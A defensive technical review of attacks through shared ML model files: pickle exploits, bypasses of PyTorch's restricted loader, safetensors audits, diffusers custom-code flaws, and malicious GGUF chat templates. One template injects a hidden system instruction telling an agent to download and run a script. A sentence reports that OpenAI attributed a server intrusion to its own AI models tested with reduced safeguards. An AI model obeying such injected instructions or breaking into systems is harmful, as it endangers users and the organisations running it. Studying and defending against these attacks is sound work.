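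Pradhan and colleagues excluded models that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged from their set of harmless files. Those scanners include PickleScan and a commercial scanner related to ModelScan, so this rule removed most of the files that could have caused a false alarm. PickleScan and ModelScan raised no false alarms on the remaining harmless files, but this doesn't show that they rarely raise them on the site as a whole.

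Ohayon and colleagues' own collection may have the opposite problem. PickleScan flagged every harmless file in it, but only 7.5% of the harmless files from Kellas and colleagues. This difference would make sense if Ohayon and colleagues' collection consisted mostly of files that the site had already marked as unsafe, but they don't explain how they selected the files.

Two studies tested ModelScan on almost the same files, from the collection made by Kellas and colleagues, and got very different results. Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged 6.3% of the harmless files, while Ohayon and colleagues found that it flagged all of them. The difference must come from the version of ModelScan or from how the researchers ran it and read its output. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as flagged if ModelScan's total number of issues was above zero. If that total includes issues other than threats,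 such as a problem reading the file, every file might be counted as flagged. ModelScan's perfect detection rate in their study would then be meaningless too, because files would be flagged whether or not they were malicious.

### Are 98% of flagged files harmless?

Ohayon and colleagues write that about 98% of flagged files on Hugging Face are wrongly flagged, and blame scanners that treat functions such as `getattr` as unsafe. They give no source for the number, but it may come from Zhao and colleagues, whom they mention in the next sentence. Zhao and colleagues listed 3,853 calls to risky functions in pickle files, of which 3,775 (98%) were to `getattr`. They checked the arguments of these calls and found no malicious use.

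If that is the source, Ohayon and colleagues changed its meaning. Zhao and colleagues counted calls, and a single file can contain many of them. The 98% is also the share of risky calls that used one particular function, not the share of alarms that were false.

JFrog gives a similar figure for models. In March 2025, it analysed all the models that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe because of pickle scanning, and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had an interest in a high number, and it decided for itself which models were harmless. Elsewhere in the same article and in its press release, JFrog instead gives 96% as the share of other scanners' false alarms that its own scanner eliminates, which is a different quantity. If 1,000 models were marked as unsafe and 500 of them were harmless, a scanner that cleared 480 of the 500 would eliminate 96%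 of the false alarms, although only 50% of the alarms were false.

The broad conclusion is still credible. Apart from `getattr`, Zhao and colleagues listed only 78 risky calls in hundreds of thousands of pickle models, so a scanner that flags every `getattr` will produce mostly false alarms. Hugging Face also says that code in model weights "is not always malicious".

### How often an alarm is right

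ModelScan flagged only 6.3% of harmless files, but malicious files are so rare that these false alarms could still make up over 96% of all alarms.

Suppose a site has a million files and one in 10,000 is malicious. This is close to the rate Zhao and colleagues found for all models, but about half the rate for pickles. Suppose also that ModelScan misses 10.7% of malicious files and flags 6.3% of harmless ones, as Kellas and colleagues measured.

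| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 63,000 | about 936,900 | 999,900 |

Only 89 of about 63,100 alarms are correct, or roughly one in 700. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 5,000 hours.

Better detection would barely raise the share of ModelScan's alarms that are right. Even if it caught all 100 malicious files, the share would be only 0.16%. The share would rise if malicious files were more common, but even at one in 1,000, about the rate that ModelTracer found, it would be only 1.4%. The false positive rate matters most. For half of the alarms to be right at the original rate of one malicious file in 10,000, the scanner could flag only about one harmless file in 11,000.

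The 252 harmless models were not a random sample of the whole site, so ModelScan's false positive rate there may not be 6.3%. But other figures also suggest that few flagged models are malicious. Protect AI's 51,700 flagged models are equivalent to 3.7% of the repositories it had scanned. If one repository in 10,000 were malicious, there would be 141 malicious repositories, so at most 0.27% of the flagged models could be malicious. JFrog's estimate for models marked as unsafe would put the malicious share below 4%.

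### Scanning as a cheap filter

Scanning looks nearly useless when a person has to investigate every alarm, but it is more useful to someone who is choosing among many similar models and can easily skip a flagged one. In the example, 11 of the roughly 937,000 files that pass are malicious, or about one in 85,000, compared with one in 10,000 before scanning. Using only the files that pass makes the danger almost nine times smaller, but it rules out 6.3% of the harmless models.

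Scanning has this benefit because most known malware is crude. Besides `getattr`, the risky functions that Zhao and colleagues found most often in pickles were `exec`, `eval` and the standard function for running operating system commands. These are obvious choices for a denylist, and PickleScan and ModelScan caught all but one of the 85 files from that study. The detection rate is high partly because searches mainly find crude malware, so the collection may be missing more careful attacks. Still, removing the crude files protected users, who could have downloaded them from a public site.

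Scanning also takes little computing time. At the average speed Ohayon and colleagues measured, PickleScan could check a million files in about two days on one computer.

A quick scan can also select files for closer examination. MalHug used one to search for risky functions. The researchers could then dismiss the 3,775 `getattr` calls by looking at their arguments, which left only 78 other calls in pickle files. Without the scan, they would have had to examine hundreds of thousands of models in detail.

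The benefit of scanning depends on the attacker not preparing for it. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are all free to download, so an attacker can test a file against them and keep changing it until it passes. The two models in the nullifAI case may have been an attempt at this. A file made this way passes every time, so the one-in-85,000 figure doesn't apply to it.

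## Can an untrusted pickle be loaded safely?

A user can limit what a file is able to do while it loads, rather than predict what it will do, as a scanner does. One way is to use a restricted loader, which executes the file's instructions but lets them use only a short list of callables. Another is isolation, where the file can call anything but runs in a container or virtual machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

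For files that contain only weights, restricted loading works well enough that PyTorch made it the default. It works less well for models that contain more than weights, and the restricted loader has had serious bugs.

### Replacing the import step

In Python's standard unpickling code, every opcode that imports something uses one method, `find_class`, which takes a module name and a function or class name and returns the object. A programmer can make a restricted loader by overriding `find_class` to check the names against an allowlist and raise an error if they aren't on it. This takes about ten lines of code and leaves the rest of the Pickle Machine unchanged.

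The check happens inside the program that executes the file, so there is no separate scanner that could read the file differently.

This design is weak because it checks a callable only when the file fetches it. After that, the file can call it with any arguments and use whatever the call returns. Kellas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers devised several ways around the allowlists of hand-written restricted loaders. These worked best when a file could reach a forbidden object through the attributes or contents of a permitted one. When the loader prevented this, the attacker had to search the permitted callables by hand for a useful one.

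A single permitted function can also undo the restriction if it unpickles something else. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* documents a restricted loader for one small part of the checkpoints produced by Megatron Core, a library for training large language models. The loader permits only plain containers, numbers and the pieces of a tensor, which are all that the matching saving function can write. One of PyTorch's usual functions for restoring those pieces starts a second, unrestricted load, so NVIDIA wrote a version that keeps the restriction on.

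Even a function with no dangerous abilities can cause harm, because the file supplies its arguments. For example, the file could call a function that creates arrays, specify an array larger than the machine's memory, and crash the program.

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's developers wrote their own Pickle Machine rather than just replacing one method. In PyTorch 2.6.0, it handles 34 of pickle's 68 opcodes and stops with an error at any other. STACK_GLOBAL is not one of the 34, so a file cannot assemble a name while it loads. It has to use GLOBAL, with the name in plain text.

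This machine never imports anything. It looks up each name in a ready-made dictionary of approved objects, which by default contains:

- PyTorch's own classes for tensors, parameters and storages, and its number types
- 13 functions that rebuild various kinds of tensor
- a few general Python types, such as sets, complex numbers and two special kinds of dictionary
- a standard function for encoding text, which pickles need to restore raw bytes.

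NumPy's functions are not there, although many checkpoints contain NumPy arrays. According to a comment in the code, PyTorch's developers left them out because they have no control over what those functions do.

The machine checks again when the file uses an object. REDUCE calls only functions in the dictionary, NEWOBJ creates instances only of classes in it, and BUILD fills in only objects of approved types. If a permitted call returned a function that isn't in the dictionary, the file still could not call it.

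Loading the 108-byte pickle from Python's own tests stops at byte 4, before any function has run, because the name there, `_reconstructor`, is not in the dictionary. The check rejects the file even though it is harmless. To load it, a user would have to approve `_reconstructor`, `_Example` and `object`.

The loader was introduced in PyTorch 1.13, in late 2022, but users had to turn it on. In version 1.13.1, it allowed little beyond PyTorch's own types and rebuilding functions. From version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that the loader would become the default. In late 2024, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the switch in the development builds in *BC-Breaking Change*. As an example of the danger, the announcement described an intern at ByteDance who had attacked the training of models on a large cluster, partly by putting exploits in checkpoints. The new default reached ordinary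 users with version 2.6, in January 2025. In the release announcement, PyTorch described it as an important security improvement that breaks compatibility with older code. Kellas and colleagues date version 2.6 to November 2024, but that is when the development builds changed.

### Exceptions and the off switch

When the loader reaches an unlisted name, it stops with an error that gives the name and two ways to continue. The user can turn off the restriction, or add the function or class to the list, either for the whole program or one part of it. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the documentation for saving and loading, advises users to add only functions and classes they trust, and to turn off the restriction only for files from a trusted source.

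Until the user removes an exception, every file the program loads can call the named function with any arguments, or create an instance of the named class and set its contents. PyTorch 2.6.0 does not allow exceptions for four modules that give access to the operating system or to Python's internals.

PyTorch also provides a function that lists the unapproved names in a checkpoint. It reads the file without executing it, so it misses types that a call creates during loading. Some of NumPy's number types appear only then, so a user who approves every name on the list may still get an error. The same limitation in a scanner can let malware through, but here it only causes inconvenience because the loader refuses whatever the list left out.

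People who can't edit the code that loads a model can control the restriction with two environment variables, which are set outside the code. One forces the restriction on everywhere, even where the code turns it off. The other turns it off, but only where the code doesn't set it either way. An organisation could use the first to override libraries that turn the restriction off, but it could not then load some of those libraries' models.

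### What the restriction costs

Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contain at least one model that needs names missing from the fixed list. The true number may be slightly higher, because they extracted the names from each file with Fickling, and this method also misses names that appear only during loading.

Those 219 repositories used only 36 unlisted callables in total, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's transformers. Adding these 36 to the list would therefore cover every callable the researchers found, but someone would first have to review each one and judge it safe.

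Megatron Core avoids refusals by registering its own classes with PyTorch as exceptions, so a malicious file gains access only to those classes. The loading function in flair turns the restriction off, which lets a malicious file access anything. PyTorch's documentation also recommends turning it off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object, so anyone who follows this advice is again relying on the file's source.

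### How the weights-only loader has failed

Ji'an Zhou, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, found that a malicious model could execute code even with the restriction on. In a report published in GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) on 18 April, Zhou points out that PyTorch's official documentation described the setting as safe. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected all PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

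The cause was that PyTorch's loading function also accepted TorchScript files, which store a model as a program that can run without Python. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, explains that a separate engine processed these files and that the weights-only setting did not cover it. Some of the engine's more than 2,000 built-in operations could read and write files. The researchers confirmed that the attack worked against Hugging Face's transformers and against vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

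Version 2.6.0 closed this route when the restricted loader is on, and turned that loader on by default. Earlier versions left it off by default, so the flaw mattered most to careful users who had turned it on and believed they were safe.

Zhou also found the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which was in the restricted Pickle Machine itself. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), from 27 January, describes two missing checks:

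- SETITEM and SETITEMS, which put entries into a dictionary, also worked on objects that were not dictionaries.
- The size that a file declared for a storage did not have to match the amount of data in the archive.

Mistakes like these can corrupt memory by making the program write outside the area reserved for an object and overwrite something else. An attacker can sometimes use this to run code. The first omission is visible in the source code of version 2.6.0. The machine checks that an object is a list before adding items to it, but it has no similar check for dictionaries. PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

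Neither flaw was a mistake in the list of permitted callables. A reviewer could find a dangerous function on the list by studying each entry, and could fix the mistake by removing that function. A shorter list would not have prevented CVE-2026-24747, because a file could exploit it with permitted types and ordinary opcodes. To find such a bug, somebody has to check how the interpreter handles each opcode with each type of object, and the check has to include the compiled code that manages PyTorch's memory. Users have to install a new version to remove the bug, because changing a setting won't remove it.

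Defenders have one advantage with interpreter bugs, because the restricted machine is only a few hundred lines of Python and a correct fix stops every file that relies on the bug.

But a fix protects only people who have it. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists as vulnerable the PyTorch packages in two releases of Debian, a version of Linux. After the 2025 flaw, some projects still required an old version of PyTorch, which left their users exposed. Others, such as Fedora, adapted the fix to an older version, so a version number alone doesn't always show whether a copy of PyTorch has the fix.

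The 2026 advisory also has an error that could keep warnings from reaching users. It lists the affected PyPI package as `pytorch`, but people install PyTorch from there as `torch`, the name the 2025 advisory uses. A tool that checks installed packages against the 2026 advisory alone could miss nearly everyone affected. The error may not have done much damage so far, because CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, knew of no attacks using the flaw as of 30 January, though it rated the potential impact as total. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) includes CISA's assessment.

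Researchers have reported other problems since. In March 2026, *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, 2026) described a different PyTorch function, used to load exported models, that could fall back on unrestricted unpickling. As in CVE-2025-32434, the danger was that loading could bypass the restricted unpickler.

The tampered-class attack by Pradhan and colleagues, which replaces the code behind a permitted name, also got past the loader in nearly every case. They believe it was the first attack to bypass the loader, but CVE-2025-32434, an earlier bypass, had been public for more than a year.

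On 27 October 2025, PyTorch added a list of the loader's limits to its documentation. The loader does not prevent denial of service, for example by a file that exhausts the machine's memory, and memory corruption might still be possible. A file could also create a malformed object that does damage later. The documentation's example is a sparse tensor, which stores only some of its values together with their positions. If the positions are wrong, later code may read or write in the wrong part of memory.

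By version 2.14, which PyTorch (2026) announced on 2 September, the loader always checked those positions, although this can be slow for large files. But PyTorch's *torch.load*, that version's documentation page for the loading function, still begins with a warning never to load data from an untrusted source.

### PickleBall: a list for each kind of model

PickleBall, a loader by Kellas and colleagues, replaces PyTorch's fixed allowlist with a separate one for each class of model. The user states which class the file should contain, and PickleBall allows only what that class seems to need.

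The program that saved a model would be the best evidence of what the model needs, but people who share models don't usually publish that program. PickleBall uses the library's source code instead because, the researchers reasoned, a model has to match the library's definition of its class for other people's programs to use it.

PickleBall makes two lists, one of callables that a file may import and a shorter one of callables that it may call:

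1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes the next class from the queue and checks whether the class has a `__reduce__` method, which specifies how to rebuild its instances.
3. If so, it adds the callable that the method returns to both lists. It then adds the types of the callable's arguments, and of any saved state, to the queue.
4. If not, it adds the class itself to the import list only. It then adds the subclasses of the class and the types of its attributes to the queue.
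5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty. Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process always ends.

The PickleBall paper describes an imaginary library in which a model has one attribute, a tensor, whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall starts with the model's class, which has no `__reduce__`, and adds it to the list of allowed imports. It then examines the tensor's class and adds the file-reading function to the lists of allowed imports and allowed calls. A malicious pickle can no longer run an operating system command, but it can still call the file-reading function with the name of a different file.

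If a class is only on the import list, the file can refer to it or create a blank instance of it with `__new__`, but can't call it in the normal way. Since PickleBall checks names, an attacker might try to rename a permitted import to match a permitted call. PickleBall prevents this by stopping BUILD from changing the attributes that hold those names.

Python programmers often don't state a variable's type, so the analysis can omit names that a model needs. PickleBall replaces these names with placeholders, or stubs, which often causes no trouble because the names belong to leftover training records. In 12 flair models, for example, PickleBall replaced such records with stubs, and the models still worked.

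#### Results

PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%), against 157 (62.3%) for the weights-only loader, and both blocked all 84 malicious ones.

The comparison slightly understates PickleBall's advantage, because PickleBall was tested more strictly. After loading, its models also had to process a sample input and give the same result as after normal unpickling. For the weights-only loader, the researchers describe only an attempt to load each model. The two MeloTTS models that load a second pickle during use passed the loading test but failed the stricter one.

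The totals also depend on which libraries supplied the most models. YOLOv11, on which PickleBall did worst, supplied 51 of the 252 models. If each of the 16 libraries counts equally, the averages are 87.7% for PickleBall and 75.0% for the weights-only loader. YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, which Kellas and colleagues attribute to inconsistent module names in the files. Handling these names better could probably raise PickleBall's result a lot.

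Models that load with stubs might still fail on other inputs, so the researchers ran the ones from flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 on larger test datasets. All gave the same results as when loaded normally, and none tried to use a stub.

PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, and the analysis needs repeating only when the library changes. It increased loading time by a median of 1.75% compared with the Python version of the Pickle Machine. Most programs use a faster version written in C, so their slowdown would be larger.

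#### Manual preparation

PickleBall is not yet fully automatic. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each. They removed some newer Python syntax that their analysis software could not read and copied type information from comments into the code. They also copied in code from other libraries when the analysis needed it.

Much of PyTorch is compiled code that PickleBall could not analyse, so for PyTorch's own classes it also used the weights-only loader's list, which PyTorch's developers wrote by hand. That list is probably why every library had between 61 and 64 permitted calls, even though no library's models used more than 11.

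### Loading in isolation

Some models need callables that no restricted loader permits. PyTorch's security policy (*SECURITY.md*) advises running untrusted models in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine. A container separates a program's files and network from the rest of the computer but shares the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so code inside it has fewer ways to affect the host computer.

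Unlike a restricted pickle loader, isolation also protects against hostile code elsewhere in a model's repository. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, a library for image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded a model from it.

How much a container or virtual machine protects the user depends on what code inside it can reach. Without a network connection, hostile code can't send stolen data to the attacker or open a reverse shell, and it has little to steal if there are no passwords or access keys inside. The user should also limit memory and running time, because a file may try to use up the machine's resources.

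It is safest to delete the whole environment after each file. Similarly, PyTorch's developers use the credentials needed to merge changes into the library only on temporary machines. Their policy acknowledges that their build jobs still share a cache that an attacker could corrupt. A folder of downloaded packages shared by several containers carries the same risk.

### Exporting only the numbers

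A user who only needs a model's weights can unpickle the file once, in isolation, and never again:

1. Create a new container or virtual machine that has the model's library but no network connection or credentials, and give it read-only access to the pickle.
2. Load the pickle there.
3. Copy the tensors into a data-only format, such as safetensors.
4. Take out only the new file, and delete everything else.
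5. Outside, check that the new file contains tensors with the expected names, shapes and number types before using it.

If the weights-only loader accepts the file, step 2 can use it inside the container. An attacker then has to defeat both the loader and the container.

If step 2 uses ordinary unpickling, hostile code runs before the export, in the same Python program. It can interfere with the export and write anything to the new file, so the new file is no more trustworthy than the pickle. The check in step 5 has to happen outside the container, with a program that reads the format without executing anything from the file. An attacker could still exploit a bug in that program.

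Hostile code may also escape the container by exploiting a kernel bug. Escaping a virtual machine is usually harder, but the software that runs virtual machines has bugs too. Users can also weaken the isolation, for example by turning on the network so that a library can download a missing file, or by giving the container access to their home folder.

Exporting only the numbers loses everything else in the pickle, such as a text model's vocabulary or settings. The user has to get these from another source, along with code that defines the model's structure. If that isn't possible, the whole model has to stay in isolation for as long as anyone uses it, because hostile code may not run until the model processes its first input. That code could read every document the user gives the model and falsify the answers. It could also copy information from the documents into the answers in hidden form,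 and the answers leave the container even when there is no network connection.

None of these methods checks whether a model's weights can be trusted. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude altered weights from the attacks PickleBall is meant to stop. Someone could train an image classifier to mislabel any picture that contains a certain mark, and its weights would load without an error in PickleBall, in the weights-only loader and in a container.

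## Do data-only formats remove the problem?

A model's weights are only numbers, so a file that stores them doesn't need to call functions. Data-only formats leave out instructions. The best-known one for weights is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. Loading a safetensors file is far safer than loading a pickle, but many models still come as pickles. A repository that uses safetensors can also still do harm through its other files or through the weights themselves.

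Formats other than pickle are not always data-only. Kellas and colleagues point out that TorchScript and H5, a format that Keras models often use, can also run code during loading. TensorFlow's SavedModel format and ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, allow operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, although the researchers knew of no real attacks.

### A 96-byte safetensors file

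According to Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the library that reads and writes the format, a safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that describes each tensor. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

A test in the library's source code, Docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, saves one tensor containing the numbers 0 to 5. The result is 96 bytes long.

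| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `64 0 0 0 0 0 0 0` | The header is 64 bytes long |
| 8–71 | `{"attn.0":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1,2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}` | There is one tensor, `attn.0` |
| 72–95 | `0 0 0 0`, `0 0 128 63`, and four more groups of four bytes | The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

The type `F32` means each number takes 32 bits, and the shape means the six numbers form a 1 × 2 × 3 block. The offsets give the tensor's start and end, counting from the first byte after the header. A header can also have an entry called `__metadata__` for short pieces of text, such as the name of the library that made the file.

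Unlike the function names in a pickle, `attn.0` is only a label. If someone changes it, a program that looks for `attn.0` will report that the tensor is missing.

### Checking the file

Before the library provides any tensors, it makes these checks:

1. The file has at least eight bytes, and the header length they give is no more than 100 million.
2. The file is long enough to contain the whole header.
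3. The header is valid JSON. Each tensor has a shape, two offsets and one of 20 permitted number types.
4. The first tensor starts at offset 0, and each of the others starts exactly where the previous one ends.
5. Each tensor's shape and number type require exactly as many bytes as its offsets allow.
6. The last tensor ends exactly at the end of the file.

In the example, the fifth check gives 1 × 2 × 3 × 32 bits = 192 bits, or 24 bytes, which matches the offsets. The sixth gives 8 + 64 + 24 = 96 bytes, the length of the file.

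Together, the last three checks ensure that every byte after the header belongs to exactly one tensor. A small file therefore can't make the library create enormous tensors, which is a danger with pickles. One of the library's tests confirms that it rejects a version of this trick, a file whose header assigns the same 16 bytes to ten tensors.

An inspector can always decide whether a safetensors file is valid, because the checks take a limited amount of reading and arithmetic. Rice's theorem doesn't apply here, because the question is about the file's layout, not what a program does. Loading a safetensors file also never calls a function chosen by the file's author, provided the safetensors library has no serious bugs. The library is a single program with public source code, so reviewers can study it once instead of studying every model.

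The checks don't test whether the numbers are right. If someone changes `F32` to `I32` (32-bit whole numbers), the example still passes, but the tensor's second number loads as 1,065,353,216 instead of 1.

### The 2023 security audit

*Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of the library that the AI organisations Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned from Trail of Bits. Two consultants examined the code for a week in March 2023 and reported ten problems, none of high severity. By late April, Hugging Face had resolved nine. It had also fixed the tenth, which concerned empty tensors, but reversed the fix because PyTorch produces such tensors.

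The most important problem was that the library didn't check for extra data at the end of a safetensors file. An attacker could therefore build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. One program might load a harmless safetensors model from it, while another loaded a Keras model, which can contain code. To demonstrate the technique, the auditors made their report both a valid PDF and a valid zip archive containing four polyglot models.

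A safetensors file could also be too short for the tensors its header described. The library uses the Rust language, which stops a program that tries to read past the end of its data, so the file could cause a crash but not corrupt memory. A similar flaw in PyTorch's weights-only loader, CVE-2026-24747, could corrupt memory.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is a fair description of the loader, but the auditors did find a way to run code through a script that came with the library for converting PyTorch files to safetensors. The script unpickled those files without any restriction. Hugging Face fixed this by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt, so anyone who uses the script on an untrusted file still has to run it in isolation.

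Different programs can also read the same header differently, because JSON text can contain the same name twice. According to Dahlgren and colleagues, the official library rejects such a header, Python's JSON reader keeps the second entry, and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different weights from one file. Hugging Face responded by clarifying the documentation, which helps only if other developers follow it. The auditors recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary layout in a future version, but the header is still JSON.

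Even the official library doesn't fully follow the documentation. The header is supposed to start with a curly bracket, but the code to check this is switched off. A note in the code says to add the check in version 0.4.0, and the library has since passed version 0.6.0. A stricter program could reject a file that the library accepts. This is harmless in itself, but attackers used similar differences between programs to get pickles past PickleScan.

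Scanners most often miss harmful pickles because the pickles call a dangerous function that isn't on the scanner's list. Safetensors removes this problem because a safetensors file can't call functions, so there is no list to keep. The 133 gadgets that PickleCloak found would be useless in one.

### How common pickles still are

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of different formats on Hugging Face at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. They counted repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, of which there were 2,296 at the start and 16,661 at the end. In March 2025:

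- 44.9% of the repositories contained at least one pickle.
- 21% contained models only in pickle format. These included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.
- The repositories with only pickles had over 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion.

The 21% may be too low. Elsewhere, the study gives the number of pickle-only repositories as 4,553, which would be 27% of the total. The 1.7 billion figure covers downloads of whole repositories, not just pickle files, and many of those users probably loaded the safetensors file. Monthly downloads of pickle repositories rose during the study, but the number of repositories in the survey grew sevenfold, so the rise doesn't show that users were moving back to pickle.

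Ohayon and colleagues counted more than 1.3 million pickle files and about 900,000 safetensors files newly uploaded to Hugging Face over two quarters, so pickles made up almost 60% of the two formats combined. This share probably overstates how often people choose pickle for weights, because some pickles, such as `training_args.bin`, don't contain weights.

In April, Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) described safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the site, used by "tens of thousands of models". This figure can't be compared with the 2025 survey because the announcement doesn't give the number of models still in pickle format.

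### New defaults in Transformers and PyTorch

Changes to the main libraries should reduce the number of new pickles. Hugging Face's transformers library used to let programmers choose between pickle and safetensors when saving a model. Version 5.0.0 removed the option, leaving only safetensors. This broke LlamaFactory, a tool for adapting language models, because its export function still tried to set the option (alm0stsurely, 2026, *The Breaking Change*).

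PyTorch has moved more slowly. PyTorch (2026) announced that the ordinary loading function in version 2.13, released in July 2026, can now open safetensors files without a separate library. But `torch.save` still uses pickle by default, according to that version's documentation. Hugging Face says it is working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models. Until that happens, programmers who follow PyTorch's basic examples will keep producing pickle files.

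New defaults also don't affect files that already exist. When somebody converts a model to safetensors, the old pickle often stays in the repository so that older programs can still load it. A user may then see the safetensors file and assume that the repository is safe, while an older program loads the pickle. The two files may also contain different weights. Deleting the pickle would remove the danger, but it would also break every program that loads it by name.

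### What safetensors cannot store

Some people keep using pickle because it can store a whole model, whereas a safetensors file contains only tensors and short text notes. Ohayon and colleagues think pickle will probably remain common, partly because sharing the rest of a model separately is inconvenient. Kellas and colleagues add that PyTorch users are familiar with pickle and that converting models between formats can be difficult.

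Safetensors also can't record that two tensors share the same numbers in memory, because the format doesn't allow tensors in a file to overlap. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, one tensor contains the numbers 1 to 9 and another refers to the even numbers inside it. If a program saves both with pickle, loads them and doubles the even numbers, the first tensor changes too.

Resuming an interrupted training run also takes more than the weights. The program needs its settings and the state of the optimizer, which adjusts the weights and keeps running records of earlier adjustments. Most of these records are numbers that would fit in a safetensors file, and PyTorch 2.8 added safetensors support to its system for saving models during training on many machines. Settings are harder to store this way because libraries often keep them in Python objects. According to Ohayon and colleagues,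 the `training_args.bin` files that transformers produces use `getattr`, so a denylist scanner may flag a repository whose weights are safe to load. Somebody who only wants to run the model doesn't need to open that file.

### Code elsewhere in the repository

A repository can also contain ordinary Python code, which some models need because their structure isn't built into any library. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to stop before running such code and ask the user to read it. The user can then approve it with the `trust_remote_code` setting.

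The three flaws in diffusers that Mascellino reported got around this safeguard. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, explain that the library loaded a model in two stages. It downloaded the repository and checked whether it needed custom code, and then it read the configuration again and loaded any code it found, without repeating the check. A repository could exploit any difference between the two stages:

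- **CVE-2026-44827:** the two stages used different rules to recognise custom code, so the second could run a file that the first had overlooked. The model could still work normally, so the user might not notice anything wrong.
- **CVE-2026-45804:** the library downloaded the configuration and the rest of the repository in separate requests. An attacker could add code in the fraction of a second between them. This would rarely work on a particular victim, but the owner of a popular repository could keep trying and catch some of the people who downloaded it.
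- **CVE-2026-44513:** this covers three further cases. In one, the model came from one repository and the code from another, but the library looked for custom code only in the first.

The flaws resemble the ones that let pickles past PickleScan because one piece of software checks the material and another uses it. An attacker could exploit any of them without a pickle, in a repository whose weights are all in safetensors. Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month. Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, fixed all three by moving the check to the point where the library loads code.

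Zaban and Shani also found a related weakness in the transformers library that affects users who have already approved a repository's code. In some cases the library downloads the newest version of the code instead of the version it first looked at, so the repository's owner can replace it with harmful code. The library prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Users can prevent this by specifying an exact version of the repository, and a signature covering the whole repository would also reveal the change.

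Datasets can carry the same risk. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers through two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The intruder then stole credentials and reached several internal systems. According to Zaban and Shani, OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own AI models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

### Chat templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files

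Many people who run language models on their own computers use GGUF, a format from 2023 that combines weights and settings in one file. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) describes scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and finding five malicious GGUF models, made by two attackers. The models had 2,428 downloads in total, but the number of people affected may be smaller, because one person can download a model several times and not everyone who downloads one uses it.

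The attacks relied on the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text given to the model. Most GGUF software runs templates in a restricted engine that can't access Python or the operating system, so the template itself can't start a program. But it can add instructions to the conversation that are hidden from the user.

One attacker's templates checked the user's message for a certain phrase. If the phrase appeared, they inserted a false system instruction telling the model to download and run a script. The instruction would do nothing in a simple chat program, but it could work if the model was controlling an agent with permission to run commands.

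The other attacker, called Mir2k, used two models with a remote-control program for Windows hidden at the end of each file. Software that loads GGUF files reads only the parts that the header describes, so it ignored the extra bytes. The templates were harmless until the day of the scan, so an earlier scan of them would have found nothing. That day, Mir2k changed them so that each model would begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would extract and start the hidden program.

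Safetensors prevents half of this attack, because the library rejects files with extra bytes at the end. It doesn't prevent the other half, because models in safetensors format also have chat templates, which are in a separate file in the repository. Inspecting a template is easier than inspecting a pickle because a template can do much less, but somebody still has to judge its purpose. Legitimate templates also add text to conversations, so a scanner can't use that alone to identify harmful text.

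The five models don't show that GGUF is safer than pickle. Düzgün scanned one format for particular tricks, and many of the 3.27 million repositories contain no GGUF file.

### Backdoors in the weights

The weights can also contain something harmful. Düzgün mentions *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. A safetensors file altered this way would pass every check, because the library accepts any numbers, even infinite ones. The hidden malware can't run by itself, though, so another program has to extract and start it.

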